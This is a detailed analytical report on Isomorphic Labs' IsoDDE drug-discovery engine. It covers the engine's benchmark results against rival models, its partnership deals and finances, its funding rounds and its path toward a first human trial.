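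With 90 ligands, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the trade-press article says it was statistically significant in several versions of the dataset. The size of the improvement is less certain. Assuming the two models' results are independent, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 3.3.

According to *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026), a ligand on this benchmark usually counts as correctly positioned if its error is below 2 ångströms. The error is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom's predicted and measured positions. Two ångströms is longer than the bond between two carbon atoms, so a prediction can pass even if it puts part of the molecule too far from the protein to form an important bond. Researchers often also check that the prediction is physically possible,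 with no overlapping atoms or impossible bond lengths.

IsoDDE's lead over AlphaFold 3 was only 11 percentage points on FoldBench, which doesn't single out unfamiliar cases in this way. It would explain both results if the models are about equally good with familiar pockets and IsoDDE's advantage is mostly in unfamiliar ones. Drug designers would benefit most from an advantage there, because chemists working on a familiar pocket already have plenty of structures to copy from.

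Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, found this result especially impressive. He told Scientific American that unfamiliar molecules were "the really hard problem" and that Isomorphic must have done "something pretty novel".

IsoDDE still got about half of the hardest cases wrong, so a team working on a new kind of target would want an experimental structure before spending months on a design. As an example of a success, Isomorphic Labs presented an inhibitor that binds in a hidden pocket between the two halves of NKG2D, a protein on immune cells. IsoDDE predicted the structure correctly and AlphaFold 3 did not. The company chose this example, so it shows the engine at its best.

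### Antibodies and an open rival

For antibodies, researchers score predictions with a measure called DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1:

DockQ = ⅓ × [F + 1/(1 + (I/1.5)²) + 1/(1 + (L/8.5)²)]

F is the fraction of the real contacts between the two proteins that the prediction reproduces. I is the backbone error, in ångströms, where the proteins meet. L is the error in the smaller protein's position when the predicted and real copies of the larger protein are lined up. A score of 0.23 is acceptable, 0.49 is medium quality and 0.80 is high quality.

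The top band is strict. A prediction would score 0.79, just below the band, if it got 80% of the contacts right and had errors of 1 ångström where the proteins meet and 3 ångströms in the smaller protein's position.

Isomorphic's main antibody test used 334 pairs whose sequences had little in common with the training data. The company says IsoDDE was 2.3 times as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as accurate as Boltz-2, the open model from MIT, but both figures compare only very accurate predictions, the top band. The percentages work out to roughly 130 such predictions for IsoDDE, 57 for AlphaFold 3 and 7 for Boltz-2.

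The comparison with AlphaFold 3 is reliable because the gap is much larger than the sampling error on 334 pairs. The 19.8 ratio is sensitive to small changes because it comes from dividing by a very small number. If Boltz-2 had got three more pairs right, the ratio would have been about 13.

Boltz-2 did much better on the antibody's most variable loop, CDR-H3, which it predicted to within 2 ångströms in 43% of cases, so it seems to have often got the loop's shape right but attached the antibody in the wrong place. IsoDDE's lead over AlphaFold 3 was also smaller on this loop, at 70% to 58%.

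With 1,000 random starting points per pair, IsoDDE's share of very accurate predictions rose from 39% to 59%, and its success on the loop rose to 84%. Comparing the 59% with AlphaFold 3's 17% would be misleading, because AlphaFold 3 also improves with more attempts.

An open model came close to these results within five months. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, released in July 2026, reports that OpenDDE predicted an acceptable structure for 70.0% of the antibody pairs in FoldBench. That closes about four fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE, if the groups ran the test the same way. The paper's abstract describes this accuracy as "IsoDDE-level", but its discussion of larger models mentions a remaining gap.

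OpenDDE's developers trained it on 400 graphics chips for six weeks and 64 newer ones for another week, a total of about 414,000 chip hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $830,000. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and five weeks of data preparation, as well as the years of open research the developers could build on. Still, even with the billions it has raised, Isomorphic cannot count on keeping a lead that others can nearly match with this much computing.

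The developers found that accuracy on pairs of proteins poorly predicted accuracy on small molecules, and they do not claim that OpenDDE is good at placing ligands or estimating affinity. Their result is therefore little evidence of whether open models can match IsoDDE on unfamiliar ligands.

### Binding affinity

Isomorphic compared IsoDDE's affinity estimates with free energy perturbation (FEP), the slow simulation method, on two public collections of measurements. It also used the affinity task from CASP16, the 2024 edition of the structure prediction contest.

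The score is the Pearson correlation, *r*, which measures how closely the predicted and measured values follow a straight line, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect fit. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a correlation of 0.85 accounts for 72% and 0.73 for 53%. The score reflects how well a model separates strong binders from weak ones, but not how large its errors are. A model that predicted that every molecule binds ten times more tightly than it does could still score 1.

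The table also includes later results from Genesis Molecular AI's *RUBY* (2026), a November report on a model by one of Isomorphic's American competitors. FEP+ is a widely used commercial version of FEP, and Nesso-1 is an open model released in August that follows Boltz-2's general approach. The Boltz-2 figures are the ones its developers published.

| Benchmark | Proteins | FEP+ | Boltz-2 | IsoDDE | Nesso-1 | Ruby |
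|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEP+ 4 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| OpenFE | 39 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | not given | 0.74 |
| CASP16 | 2 | not given | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Isomorphic said IsoDDE "can surpass" physics-based methods, and it clearly did on the four proteins of FEP+ 4. On the much broader OpenFE collection, the two performed about equally, though IsoDDE is much faster and needs no experimental structure. Researchers can run FEP only on proteins with good structures, so these benchmarks consist of well-studied targets. They show little about how IsoDDE would perform on a protein that nobody has crystallised, where its advantage over FEP would be greatest.

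By November, Ruby was ahead of IsoDDE on all three benchmarks, but by only 0.01 or 0.02. Nobody outside Isomorphic can tell whether such small differences are real, because the company has published only its averages. If it had published predictions for each compound, Genesis could have tested both models on the same random samples. On a set of 100 compounds, for example, a measured correlation of 0.75 is consistent with a true value between about 0.65 and 0.82.

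Ruby's method also differs in ways that could affect the result. Genesis let it see all the compounds in each list together, so its estimate for one molecule could depend on the others. Both companies may also have private data, and Genesis says it trained Ruby partly on its own measurements. IsoDDE no longer seemed to have a clear lead on these three tests nine months after Isomorphic announced it.

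A model may also score well on these tests while capturing less about how molecules bind than its score suggests. In *STORM*, Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) describe a model that never uses a protein's three-dimensional structure. It combines 15 small neural networks, whose inputs are chemical descriptions of the molecule and labels such as the protein's family. It learns from past measurements which chemical changes tend to make molecules bind more tightly, then applies those patterns to other proteins.

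STORM did about as well as Boltz-2 on all three benchmarks in the table, and better on a set of more recent measurements, while running more than 100,000 times as fast. For FEP+ 4 and OpenFE, its developers removed from the training data proteins at least 90% identical to the test proteins, though more distant relatives could remain. For CASP16, they removed only exact matches of protein and molecule.

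A model can therefore equal Boltz-2 on these tests without information about the pocket's structure. This doesn't explain IsoDDE's results, which were well above Boltz-2's. Isomorphic also found that IsoDDE did about equally well on molecules with low, medium and high similarity to its training data, which suggests it didn't rely on chemical resemblance alone.

Scores may also be lower in active drug projects. Genesis tested several models on 22,036 measurements covering five proteins, from its work with the drug company Incyte. Boltz-2's correlation fell to 0.45 and Ruby's to 0.59. Some of the fall was to be expected, because several measurements came from living cells, where the result also depends on whether the molecule can get inside. If IsoDDE's scores fell by a similar proportion, they would be between 0.5 and 0.6. Predictions with that accuracy would still help chemists choose what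 to make next, but would leave most of the variation unexplained.

Genesis stood to gain from showing that its rivals did badly on Genesis's data, but it also tested its own model on current projects and published the lower score.

### Cryptic pockets and the cereblon example

Researchers score a ranking of amino acids like the one IsoDDE produces by working down the list and calculating precision and recall at each step. *Precision* is the share of the amino acids so far that touch the ligand, and *recall* is the share of the pocket's amino acids already found. The score is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores about the same as the fraction of the protein's amino acids that are in the pocket. For a protein with 15 of its 300 amino acids in the pocket, that fraction is 0.05.

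IsoDDE scored 0.75 on pockets in general, which is good, particularly since it uses only the sequence. On cryptic pockets it scored 0.17, meaning that on average only about one in six of the amino acids it ranked highly belonged to the pocket. That beat P2Rank's 0.10, but P2Rank searches a given structure for hollows, so it is at an obvious disadvantage when the hollow is closed.

That 0.17 is hard to reconcile with Isomorphic's claim that its engine is nearly as accurate as crystal soaking, which laboratories use partly to find cryptic pockets.

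The company's main example is cereblon. In the first stage of the test, IsoDDE used only the protein's sequence to find both the thalidomide pocket and the cryptic pocket that Dippon and colleagues had reported.

In the second stage, Isomorphic gave the engine the formulas of two ligands, and it predicted how each would sit in the protein. According to the trade-press article, the error was 0.12 ångströms for lenalidomide, a cancer drug related to thalidomide, and 0.33 ångströms for SB-405483, which binds in the new pocket. These errors are comparable to the uncertainty in many experimental structures.

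Only the new pocket was a real test of generalisation. Laboratories have been publishing structures of cereblon with thalidomide-like drugs since 2014, so the engine's training data probably included many examples of those drugs in the other pocket. Dippon and colleagues discovered the new pocket too recently for it to appear in older public data. Outsiders cannot check whether IsoDDE was trained on a private structure of cereblon, or on another protein with a similar pocket.

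A *retrospective* test such as this one, in which the experimenters already know the answer, can show that a model can find it, but not how often the model would succeed, because the company can pick its best case. Suppose an engine finds one cryptic pocket in ten. If its makers try it on 20 recent discoveries, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one right, which would make an impressive example. The score of 0.17 across the whole test set is a better guide to what a user should expect.

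It would also help to know whether IsoDDE marked any other sites on cereblon, since Isomorphic's announcement mentions only two. If those were its only strong predictions, a laboratory could have confirmed the new site with a few experiments, but if they were among ten, most of the work of discovery would have remained.

### The dispute over secrecy

Other researchers could test AlphaFold 2 and 3, which came with detailed papers. For IsoDDE, outsiders have only the company's claims. amorehead called the results compelling but pointed out that nobody else could verify them without being able to run the model, at least through a web service. The blogger worried that other companies would follow Isomorphic's example and independent checking would become rarer across the field.

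The blogger also noticed that the company had reported nothing on DNA or RNA, which AlphaFold 3 can handle. Isomorphic may have specialised its models for proteins and drugs, or may not have been ready to publish those results.

Another objection is that comparing models means little if one had better data. Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparisons for this reason, writing that "differences in performance may simply reflect differences in training data". Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, had made a similar point in February, noting that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to get access to drug companies' private structures and that nobody could therefore tell how much these had helped.

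Isomorphic stated a cutoff date for its data, 1 January 2023, and Genesis applied the same cutoff to the public measurements it used to train Ruby. This makes it less likely that the training data included the test answers, but it doesn't exclude older private data. A drug company's archive could contain thousands of unpublished structures and measurements from before 2023, some of them similar to the test cases.

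The objection makes the results nearly useless to researchers who want to know which methods work, because they can't tell whether to copy Isomorphic's algorithms or look for more data. Investors and partners may not care where the accuracy comes from, but they should care whether private data made the test cases familiar. If it did, the engine would do worse on new targets than it did in the tests.

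Isomorphic has not answered this in detail, beyond Jaderberg's general remark about computing power, data and algorithms. He said he hoped the technical report would "galvanize" other teams. Gabriele Corso of Boltz called the results a baseline "to match — but also to pass". Genesis's work somewhat supports Corso's view that public data still has more to offer. Its researchers checked public affinity records against the original documents and found, for instance, that two major databases had attached measurements for 885 compounds to the wrong protein.

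Isomorphic probably kept its method secret for commercial reasons, though Jaderberg did not say so explicitly. After AlphaFold 3 appeared in a journal, other groups built models with the same design that came close to matching it. Isomorphic's partners pay for predictions they can't get elsewhere, and its own projects benefit if competitors have worse tools. Publishing the method would have given up that advantage. OpenDDE's rapid progress on antibodies suggests that secrecy may protect it for months rather than years.

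Isomorphic could allow outside tests of the model while keeping its method secret. It could publish its individual predictions for the public affinity benchmarks, which would allow proper statistical comparisons and reveal little about how the engine works. It could also let an independent group send it sequences and ligands from unpublished structures and score its predictions. Neither step would show how much of the accuracy comes from private data, but the second would show whether the engine works on cases that nobody could have trained it on.

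### Predictions before the answer is known

CASP's contests are *blind*, so the original CASP16 entrants had to submit their affinity estimates before seeing the measurements. Isomorphic reported its CASP16 score in February 2026, long after the contest had ended. Even if its researchers kept the answers out of the training data, the answers could have influenced their decisions, such as which version of the model to report. Genesis acknowledges that Ruby's CASP16 result is also retrospective.

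A *prospective* test goes further, because researchers use the model's predictions to choose which experiments to run. The CACHE challenges, a public–private series of contests, test software this way on the search for a first molecule that binds to a given protein. Each team uses its software to choose compounds, and the organisers have them tested in a laboratory. None of the results in Isomorphic's February announcement came from a prospective test.

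The company has since said that its designs work in the laboratory. In October, 凤凰网 reported Jaderberg as saying that experiments had confirmed new molecules from the engine, including some that act through new biological mechanisms. The positive preclinical results that Isomorphic Labs mentioned in November would also count as prospective evidence if they came from molecules the engine had designed. The company did not say in either case how many molecules it had made or how many had failed.

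The number of failures matters because chemists using older methods also find good molecules eventually. Isomorphic would need to show that its teams reach a comparable molecule after making fewer compounds, or that they succeed on targets where others have given up. Genesis admits that its own evidence falls short of this standard. It tested Ruby on measurements in the order the laboratory made them, but could not show how following the model's advice would have changed which compounds the chemists made.

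## Partnerships, costs and how long the money lasts

Isomorphic has no drug to sell, so its money comes mostly from investors and partly from larger drug companies. Its four research partners are Eli Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson and MSD (Merck in the United States and Canada). In May, R&D World described the partnerships as sources of validation and revenue while the company's own projects mature. The revenue known so far is small compared with the $2.1 billion Series B.

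### How a partnership pays

In a typical deal, the drug company chooses one or more targets and the designer looks for molecules that act on them. The drug company can pay in four ways. An *upfront payment* is due on signing, and the designer keeps it even if the project fails. *Research funding* covers some of the designer's costs. *Milestone payments* are due only if a project reaches agreed steps, such as the start of a trial, a regulator's approval or a certain level of sales. *Royalties* are a percentage of sales.

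The drug company usually gets the exclusive right to develop and sell the molecule. It also pays for the trials and keeps most of the income if they succeed. On a drug with sales of $1 billion a year and a royalty of 10%, the designer would receive $100 million a year at almost no further cost. The drug company would keep the other $900 million, from which it must pay for manufacturing and marketing and recover the cost of the trials.

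Isomorphic keeps all rights to the drugs it develops alone, but has to pay for their early trials. Fortune (2025) reported that Isomorphic planned to license these drugs to other companies after early-stage trials. A drug that has proved safe in people sells for much more than an untested molecule.

### The four partners

| Partner | Announced | Scope | Kind of drug | Upfront | Possible milestones |
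|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Undisclosed number of targets | Small molecules | $45 million | $1.7 billion |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Three targets | Small molecules | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion |
| Novartis (extension) | February 2025 | Up to three more programmes | Not stated | "Same financial terms" | "Same financial terms" |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several targets | Small molecules and biologics | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
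| MSD | November 2026 | Research collaboration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Isomorphic signed the Lilly and Novartis deals in the last quarter of 2023, according to Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024), and announced them in January 2024. Novartis also agreed to pay some of Isomorphic's research costs. None of the partners has named a target. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't check who owns the molecules, but Lilly and Novartis presumably have the usual rights to develop and sell them.

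Novartis expanded the collaboration thirteen months later. In Pharma Focus Europe's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Novartis Collaboration Expansion* (2025), the company attributed the expansion to progress in the first year's research. Isomorphic did not give an amount, but if "the same financial terms" means the same payment for each programme, three more programmes would bring in another $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestones. This is the most informative of the deals because Novartis agreed to it after seeing a year of results that nobody outside the two companies has seen.

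The Johnson & Johnson deal covers more kinds of drug. In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said its engine can design small molecules, antibodies, peptides (short chains of amino acids) and molecular glues, which are small molecules that make two proteins stick together. Thalidomide and its relatives work this way, by attaching other proteins to a protein called cereblon. Isomorphic used cereblon to demonstrate IsoDDE three weeks after the announcement.

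Isomorphic Labs said it makes the predictions and designs on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and is responsible for moving the projects forward. This arrangement lets Isomorphic work on more targets without paying for the experiments, but it also means Johnson & Johnson decides which molecules to continue with and how quickly.

The MSD deal came on 19 November 2026, two days after the Series C. The summaries of Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, and TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C* describe the deal as a research deal and do not list any payments or targets.

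There is no public record of any partner making a milestone payment to Isomorphic. The "key milestones" that Jaderberg mentioned in May were in the company's own projects, so they would not have triggered one. Isomorphic may still have received some, because partners often make a small milestone payment when a designer delivers a promising molecule, years before a trial, and companies don't always announce it.

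### What the headline totals are worth

News reports often put the combined value of the Lilly and Novartis deals at "nearly $3 billion". The exact total is $2,982.5 million, of which $82.5 million (2.8%) is upfront payments. Isomorphic will receive the other $2.9 billion only if several drugs succeed, and some of it probably only if they sell very well.

The Novartis deal illustrates how much such promises might be worth. It offers up to $1.2 billion for three targets, an average of $400 million each. The table's split of that $400 million is invented but plausible. The chances of reaching each step come from success rates that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010, except in the last row, which assumes that half of approved drugs meet their sales targets.

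| Step | Payment ($ million) | Chance of reaching it | Expected payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate nominated | 10 | 51% | 5.1 |
| Phase 1 begins | 15 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Phase 2 begins | 25 | 19% | 4.8 |
| Phase 3 begins | 50 | 6.5% | 3.2 |
| Drug approved | 100 | 4.1% | 4.1 |
| Sales targets met | 200 | 2.1% | 4.1 |
| Total | 400 | | 26.6 |

On these assumptions, a promise of $400 million is worth about $27 million on average, or 7% of the headline figure. Most of the expected money comes from the early steps, even though they have the smallest payments. The money would also arrive over more than a decade, which reduces its value further.

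Isomorphic hopes to beat the usual success rates. If its drugs were twice as likely to pass Phase 2 and nothing else changed, the expected payment would rise to $38 million. The increase would be useful but modest for an improvement the industry has wanted for decades. Novartis would get most of the benefit because it would own the successful drug. Isomorphic therefore has a strong reason to develop some drugs itself if it believes in its engine.

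The upfront payments also show how much the partners risked. Lilly spent about $9.3 billion on research and development in 2023, so its $45 million payment was less than two days' spending. The payment shows that Lilly thought Isomorphic was worth trying, but that is a much weaker endorsement than "nearly $3 billion" suggests.

### Revenue, losses and staff

UK companies must file annual accounts with Companies House. When Isomorphic announced the Series B, its main UK company, Isomorphic Labs Limited, had filed accounts up to 2024. The 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026. The 2022 and 2023 figures in the table come mainly from Sifted, and those for 2024 from a summary of the Companies House filings.

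| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 43 | 71 | 125 |
| Staff costs | £7 million | £20 million | not given |
| Research and development | £12 million | £49 million | not given |
| Loss after tax | £17 million | £60 million | about £72 million (estimate) |
| Cash at year end | not given | £25 million | £26 million |
| Net assets at year end | not given | £12 million | £123 million |

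The 2024 loss is an estimate from the balance sheet. Alphabet put £182 million into the company that summer through an American holding company, but net assets rose by only £110 million, which implies a loss of roughly £72 million. The actual loss could be larger, because share awards to staff can count as a cost without reducing net assets.

Isomorphic reported no turnover for 2023, only $583,000 of other operating income from the Lilly and Novartis deals. That small figure is consistent with the partners having paid, because a company usually spreads an upfront payment over the years of research it funds and records the rest as a liability until it does the work. The two upfront payments came to about £65 million at the exchange rate of the time, slightly more than the 2023 loss, so they could fund the company for about one year at its size then.

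At least £29 million of the 2023 research spending went on things other than salaries, probably including computing and outside laboratories. Sifted did not report how much of this went to Google or DeepMind. Isomorphic uses technology it developed with them and may rent its computers from Google. UK accounting rules allow a wholly owned subsidiary to leave dealings with other companies in the same group out of its accounts, and Isomorphic had no outside shareholders until 2025. If it does pay Google for computing, some of the money Alphabet invests in it returns to Alphabet.

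### How long the Series B would last

A company's *runway* is how long its cash will last at its present rate of spending. At $1.35 to the pound, the estimated 2024 loss was about $97 million. The $2.1 billion would cover a loss of that size every year for almost 22 years. At 4% interest, the money would also earn $84 million in its first year, enough to cover most of that year's loss.

But that rate of spending was long out of date by May 2026. The company had grown from 125 employees in 2024 to more than 300 by November 2025. Its loss per employee was about £850,000 in 2023 and £570,000 in 2024. At those rates, a company of 300 would lose roughly $230 million to $340 million a year, excluding the cost of any trials.

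Paul and colleagues put the cost of testing one drug at $15 million in Phase 1, $40 million in Phase 2 and $150 million in Phase 3, not counting failures or the cost of capital. Prices have risen by about half since that estimate, so the same trials would cost roughly $23 million, $60 million and $225 million today. With four drugs in Phase 1 and two in Phase 2 at once, Isomorphic would spend a little over $100 million a year on trials.

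Adding the cost of trials brings the total to about $340 million to $450 million a year, so $300 million to $500 million is a reasonable range for the company's first years of testing drugs in people. This estimate is based on old accounts and industry averages because Isomorphic has published no budget. The next table shows how long the $2.1 billion would last at several rates of spending, ignoring interest, payments from partners and any money left from the Series A.

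| Spending | Per year | Series B alone | Series B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated 2024 loss | $97 million | 22 years | 73 years |
| First trials, low estimate | $300 million | 7 years | 24 years |
| First trials, high estimate | $500 million | 4.2 years | 14 years |
| Several large trials and far more computing | $1 billion | 2.1 years | 7 years |

Most biotech companies raise enough money for two or three years, then return to investors when they have new results. The Series B would last Isomorphic longer than that under all but the last of these assumptions.

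### Why it raised $5 billion six months later

Even if Isomorphic spent $500 million a year, it would have used only about $250 million, or 12% of the Series B, by the time it announced the Series C on 17 November. It had been negotiating the new round since early October at the latest. Unless its costs are several times higher than these estimates, it did not need the money soon.

Isomorphic Labs explained what the money was for but not why it wanted the money then. The main additions to its May plans were bioengineering infrastructure and partners to help it understand disease.

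Isomorphic doesn't need $5 billion for trials alone in the near term. Ten Phase 1 trials would cost about $225 million, and the company had not started any. The sum makes more sense if Hassabis is serious about producing hundreds of drugs a year. Testing 100 new drugs in Phase 1 each year would cost more than $2 billion, but Isomorphic is years away from having that many candidates.

Computing costs are harder to assess. OpenDDE, the open model that came close to IsoDDE on antibodies, took roughly $830,000 of computing to train. A model a hundred times as expensive would still use less than 2% of the Series C. Models of disease could cost far more, mainly because public data on how diseases work is much patchier than public data on protein structures. Isomorphic might have to pay laboratories for years of new experiments, and its plan to recruit biology partners suggests that it knows this.

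The infrastructure could cost billions if it means data centres, automated laboratories or factories. Without more detail, it is unclear whether it was the main reason for the round or a minor one.

Market conditions explain the timing better than any of these costs. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (pharmaphorum, 2026) describes the round as another sign of investors' appetite for AI companies and reports that Isomorphic had more offers than it accepted. The company's valuation had probably risen steeply too. Isomorphic sold a tenth of the company at the $50 billion valuation reported during the November talks, but would have had to sell a quarter to raise the same $5 billion in May at a post-money valuation of $20 billion, the higher of the two outside estimates.

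That price might not have lasted. Eluri reported that investors were becoming less willing to back companies just because they were labelled AI, and were moving towards those with drugs already in trials. Isomorphic was about to begin trials, and a poor first result could have made the next round much more expensive. Raising the money beforehand passed that risk to the new investors. Isomorphic has not given this as a reason.

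Going public instead would have been unusual for a British biotech company at the time. European Biotechnology reported that none listed on a stock exchange in the second quarter of 2026.

The larger sum also gives Isomorphic a choice it did not have in 2025, when it planned to license out its own drugs after early trials. It could now keep the best ones through Phase 2 trials, which most drugs fail, and then either sell the rights at a far higher price or keep them. At the usual success rates, taking ten drugs into Phase 1 and continuing with those that pass would cost about $1 billion and produce one or two that succeed in Phase 3. At that rate, the Series C could pay for about fifty drugs if Isomorphic spent it on nothing else.

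## The path to the first human trial

R&D World interviewed Jaderberg for an article of 6 November 2026 and reported that Isomorphic's own projects in cancer, immunology and inflammation were all still preclinical. The company was aiming to start its first human trials by the end of the year, having missed the same target a year earlier.

### The company's own drugs

Isomorphic has not named a target or a molecule from any of these projects. In its published example of an AI agent designing a drug, the company calls the protein only "Target D". It has named cereblon and NKG2D, but only as tests of its software, and it hasn't said that it is developing drugs against either.

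The projects seem to be at different stages. Isomorphic Labs says on its website that its "lead internal programs" are "now advancing towards the clinic". But the company has also advertised for computational chemists to help choose new targets and improve molecules that are not yet good enough to nominate as candidates.

Isomorphic Labs has not announced a formal nomination of a molecule for human trials. Its Series B announcement refers to "drug candidates", which strictly would mean the company had chosen at least two molecules to take into trials, but companies often use the term for any promising molecule.

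Isomorphic's first trial will probably test a cancer drug. That was the plan in July 2025, when Murdoch was still president, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Cancer is a practical choice for a first trial. Regulators ask for fewer animal tests beforehand, because patients who have run out of other treatments may accept risks that would be wrong for healthy volunteers. A shrinking tumour can also give an early sign that the drug works. But the November announcement didn't specify which drug would be first, so the plan may have changed. A partner could also test an Isomorphic molecule first, on its own timetable.

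### From a chosen molecule to a first dose

After nominating a candidate, a company usually needs 12 to 18 months to prepare the first trial. The durations below are typical for the industry, and many steps overlap. Isomorphic has not published a schedule.

| Step | Usual duration | Could better predictions shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 6–12 months for a small molecule, 12–18 for an antibody | Slightly, by favouring molecules that are easy to make |
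| Animal toxicology | 6–9 months | Not the studies themselves, but fewer candidates might fail them |
| Writing the application | 2–3 months | No, though other AI tools can help with drafting |
| Regulator's review | 30 days, or longer if there are questions | No |
| Ethics approval and hospital contracts | 1–6 months | No |
| Recruiting and screening the first patient | 2–8 weeks | No |

The developer first has to make enough of the drug. Discovery chemists usually make milligrams or grams of a compound, but the animal studies and the first trial can require kilograms. A method that works in a flask may be dangerous or far too expensive at that scale, so the chemists often have to devise a new one. They also look for a solid form that dissolves well and remains stable in storage. Antibodies take longer because the manufacturer must develop a line of living cells that produces them reliably.

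Toxicologists begin with short studies to find the range of doses that animals tolerate. The main studies follow, usually in rats and in either dogs or monkeys. The animals typically receive the drug for about four weeks, and pathologists then examine dozens of their tissues under a microscope. With preparation, pathology and reporting, the main studies take about half a year. Developers also test for damage to DNA and for effects on the heart, lungs and nervous system. Developers of drugs for advanced cancer can leave the DNA tests until later.

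The animal results determine the first human dose. Small animals generally clear drugs faster for their weight than people do, so toxicologists adjust for body surface area. The standard American method for healthy volunteers is

starting dose = highest dose harmless to the animal × (animal factor ÷ human factor) ÷ 10

with doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The factor is 6 for a rat, 20 for a dog and 37 for an adult human. Suppose the highest harmless dose is 50 mg/kg in rats and 10 mg/kg in dogs. These correspond to 8.1 and 5.4 mg/kg in a person. The developer takes the lower figure and divides it by ten for safety, which gives 0.54 mg/kg, or about 32 mg for someone weighing 60 kg. Trials in advanced cancer can start closer to the toxic dose, because a very low dose would be unlikely to help the patients who receive it.

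In the United States, the developer then submits the animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in an *investigational new drug application*. The trial may begin after 30 days if the FDA has not objected and an ethics committee has approved it. In the UK, the medicines regulator and an ethics committee review a single application together. They normally respond within 30 days, often with questions that add a few weeks.

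Meanwhile the developer signs contracts with hospitals and trains their staff. Clinics that specialise in healthy volunteers can fill a trial quickly, but finding patients with a particular cancer mutation may take months. Screening each patient before the first dose can then take up to four weeks.

IsoDDE can do little to speed up any of this, since a four-week animal study takes just as long however the chemists found the molecule. Better predictions would help mainly by making the first candidate less likely to fail. The Eli Lilly success rates used above for the Novartis deal imply that about 31% of candidates fail between nomination and the first trial. If each failure causes a nine-month delay before a substitute catches up, failures add an average of four months for every drug that reaches a trial. Halving the failure rate would reduce that to under two months, a small saving compared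 with the four and a half years it usually takes to find and improve a molecule.

Predictions might eventually replace some animal tests. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with antibodies, and listed computer models of toxicity among the alternatives. Isomorphic's engine assesses toxicity, according to 凤凰网, but the company has not published results that show whether a regulator could rely on it.

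### How the trial date moved

In 2025 Hassabis said Isomorphic would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, according to *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*. That July, Murdoch told Fortune that trials were the "next big milestone" and that people in the London office were working with AI to design cancer drugs "right now". No trial had started by the end of the year, and in January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026.

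Jaderberg was less specific, telling the WIRED Health conference in London on 16 April that the company was "gearing up to go into the clinic" without giving a date. His description of the company's progress had hardly changed by September, when he wrote that "our hypothesis has been proven" and that preclinical data was helping the company "to gear up for clinical developments", as Dina reported.

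None of these statements included a reason for the delay. On ordinary timings, Isomorphic would have needed to nominate a candidate by about the end of 2024 to meet the 2025 target, and at that point it had not yet raised outside money or hired a chief medical officer. The target may have been too optimistic. A candidate may also have failed in animals, which is common and could by itself delay a trial by most of a year. Or Isomorphic may have dropped an acceptable molecule because its improving models had found a better one. That would be a good reason for a delay, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from the others.

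The 2026 target was still barely possible in November. Isomorphic would have had to apply by about 3 November to treat its first patient by 31 December, allowing 30 days for FDA review and four weeks for screening. Jaderberg said on 2 November that the work was still preclinical, but that doesn't rule out an application, because a project remains preclinical until someone takes the drug. Faster screening would have allowed a few more weeks, and a first trial in Australia might have too. For most new drugs there, an ethics committee reviews the plan and the developer only has to notify the regulator.

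Isomorphic Labs did not report a trial application or a first dose when it announced the Series C on 17 November. Hassabis said only that the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company could have applied without the public knowing, since the FDA keeps applications confidential. American law also doesn't require developers to list Phase 1 trials on the public register, although many do. If Isomorphic announces that a trial has "started", it could mean that a regulator has approved the trial or a hospital has begun recruiting, some weeks before anyone receives the drug.

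A delay of a few months would matter little in a process that takes more than a decade. But a second missed deadline would be a reason to discount the company's other forecasts, particularly about how quickly it can produce drugs.

### The clinical team

In June 2025 Isomorphic Labs appointed Ben Wolf, a physician, as its first chief medical officer and opened its office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Wolf had already taken computer-designed molecules into trials as chief medical officer of Relay Therapeutics, an American company that uses simulations of moving proteins to design cancer drugs. A chief medical officer usually decides which patients to study and how to raise the dose, and oversees patient safety.

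The office gives Isomorphic access to one of the world's largest concentrations of biotech companies and research hospitals. Many people there have run early cancer trials and would be hard to recruit to an AI company in London. Soon after Wolf's appointment, Murdoch said the company was "staffing up" for trials.

Its chief scientific officer, Miles Congreve, also has long experience in conventional drug discovery. He has helped design 29 drugs that reached human trials and is a co-inventor of ribociclib, a breast cancer drug sold as Kisqali, according to Isomorphic Labs' *Meet the people leading Iso*. He writes there that in more than 25 years of drug discovery "we get things wrong more times than we get them right".

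Isomorphic doesn't need a large staff to run one small trial, because biotech companies usually hire a contract research organisation to monitor the hospitals and collect the data. The developer still has to choose the patients and the measurements, and these choices largely determine how much it learns from the trial.

Some of the Series B money is for what the company calls "translational and clinical development infrastructure". Translational research connects laboratory results with patients. It might produce a blood test that shows whether a drug is acting on its target, or a way to identify the patients most likely to benefit. Having these tools ready before the first dose would make even a small trial much more informative.

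### What a Phase 1 trial would show about the engine

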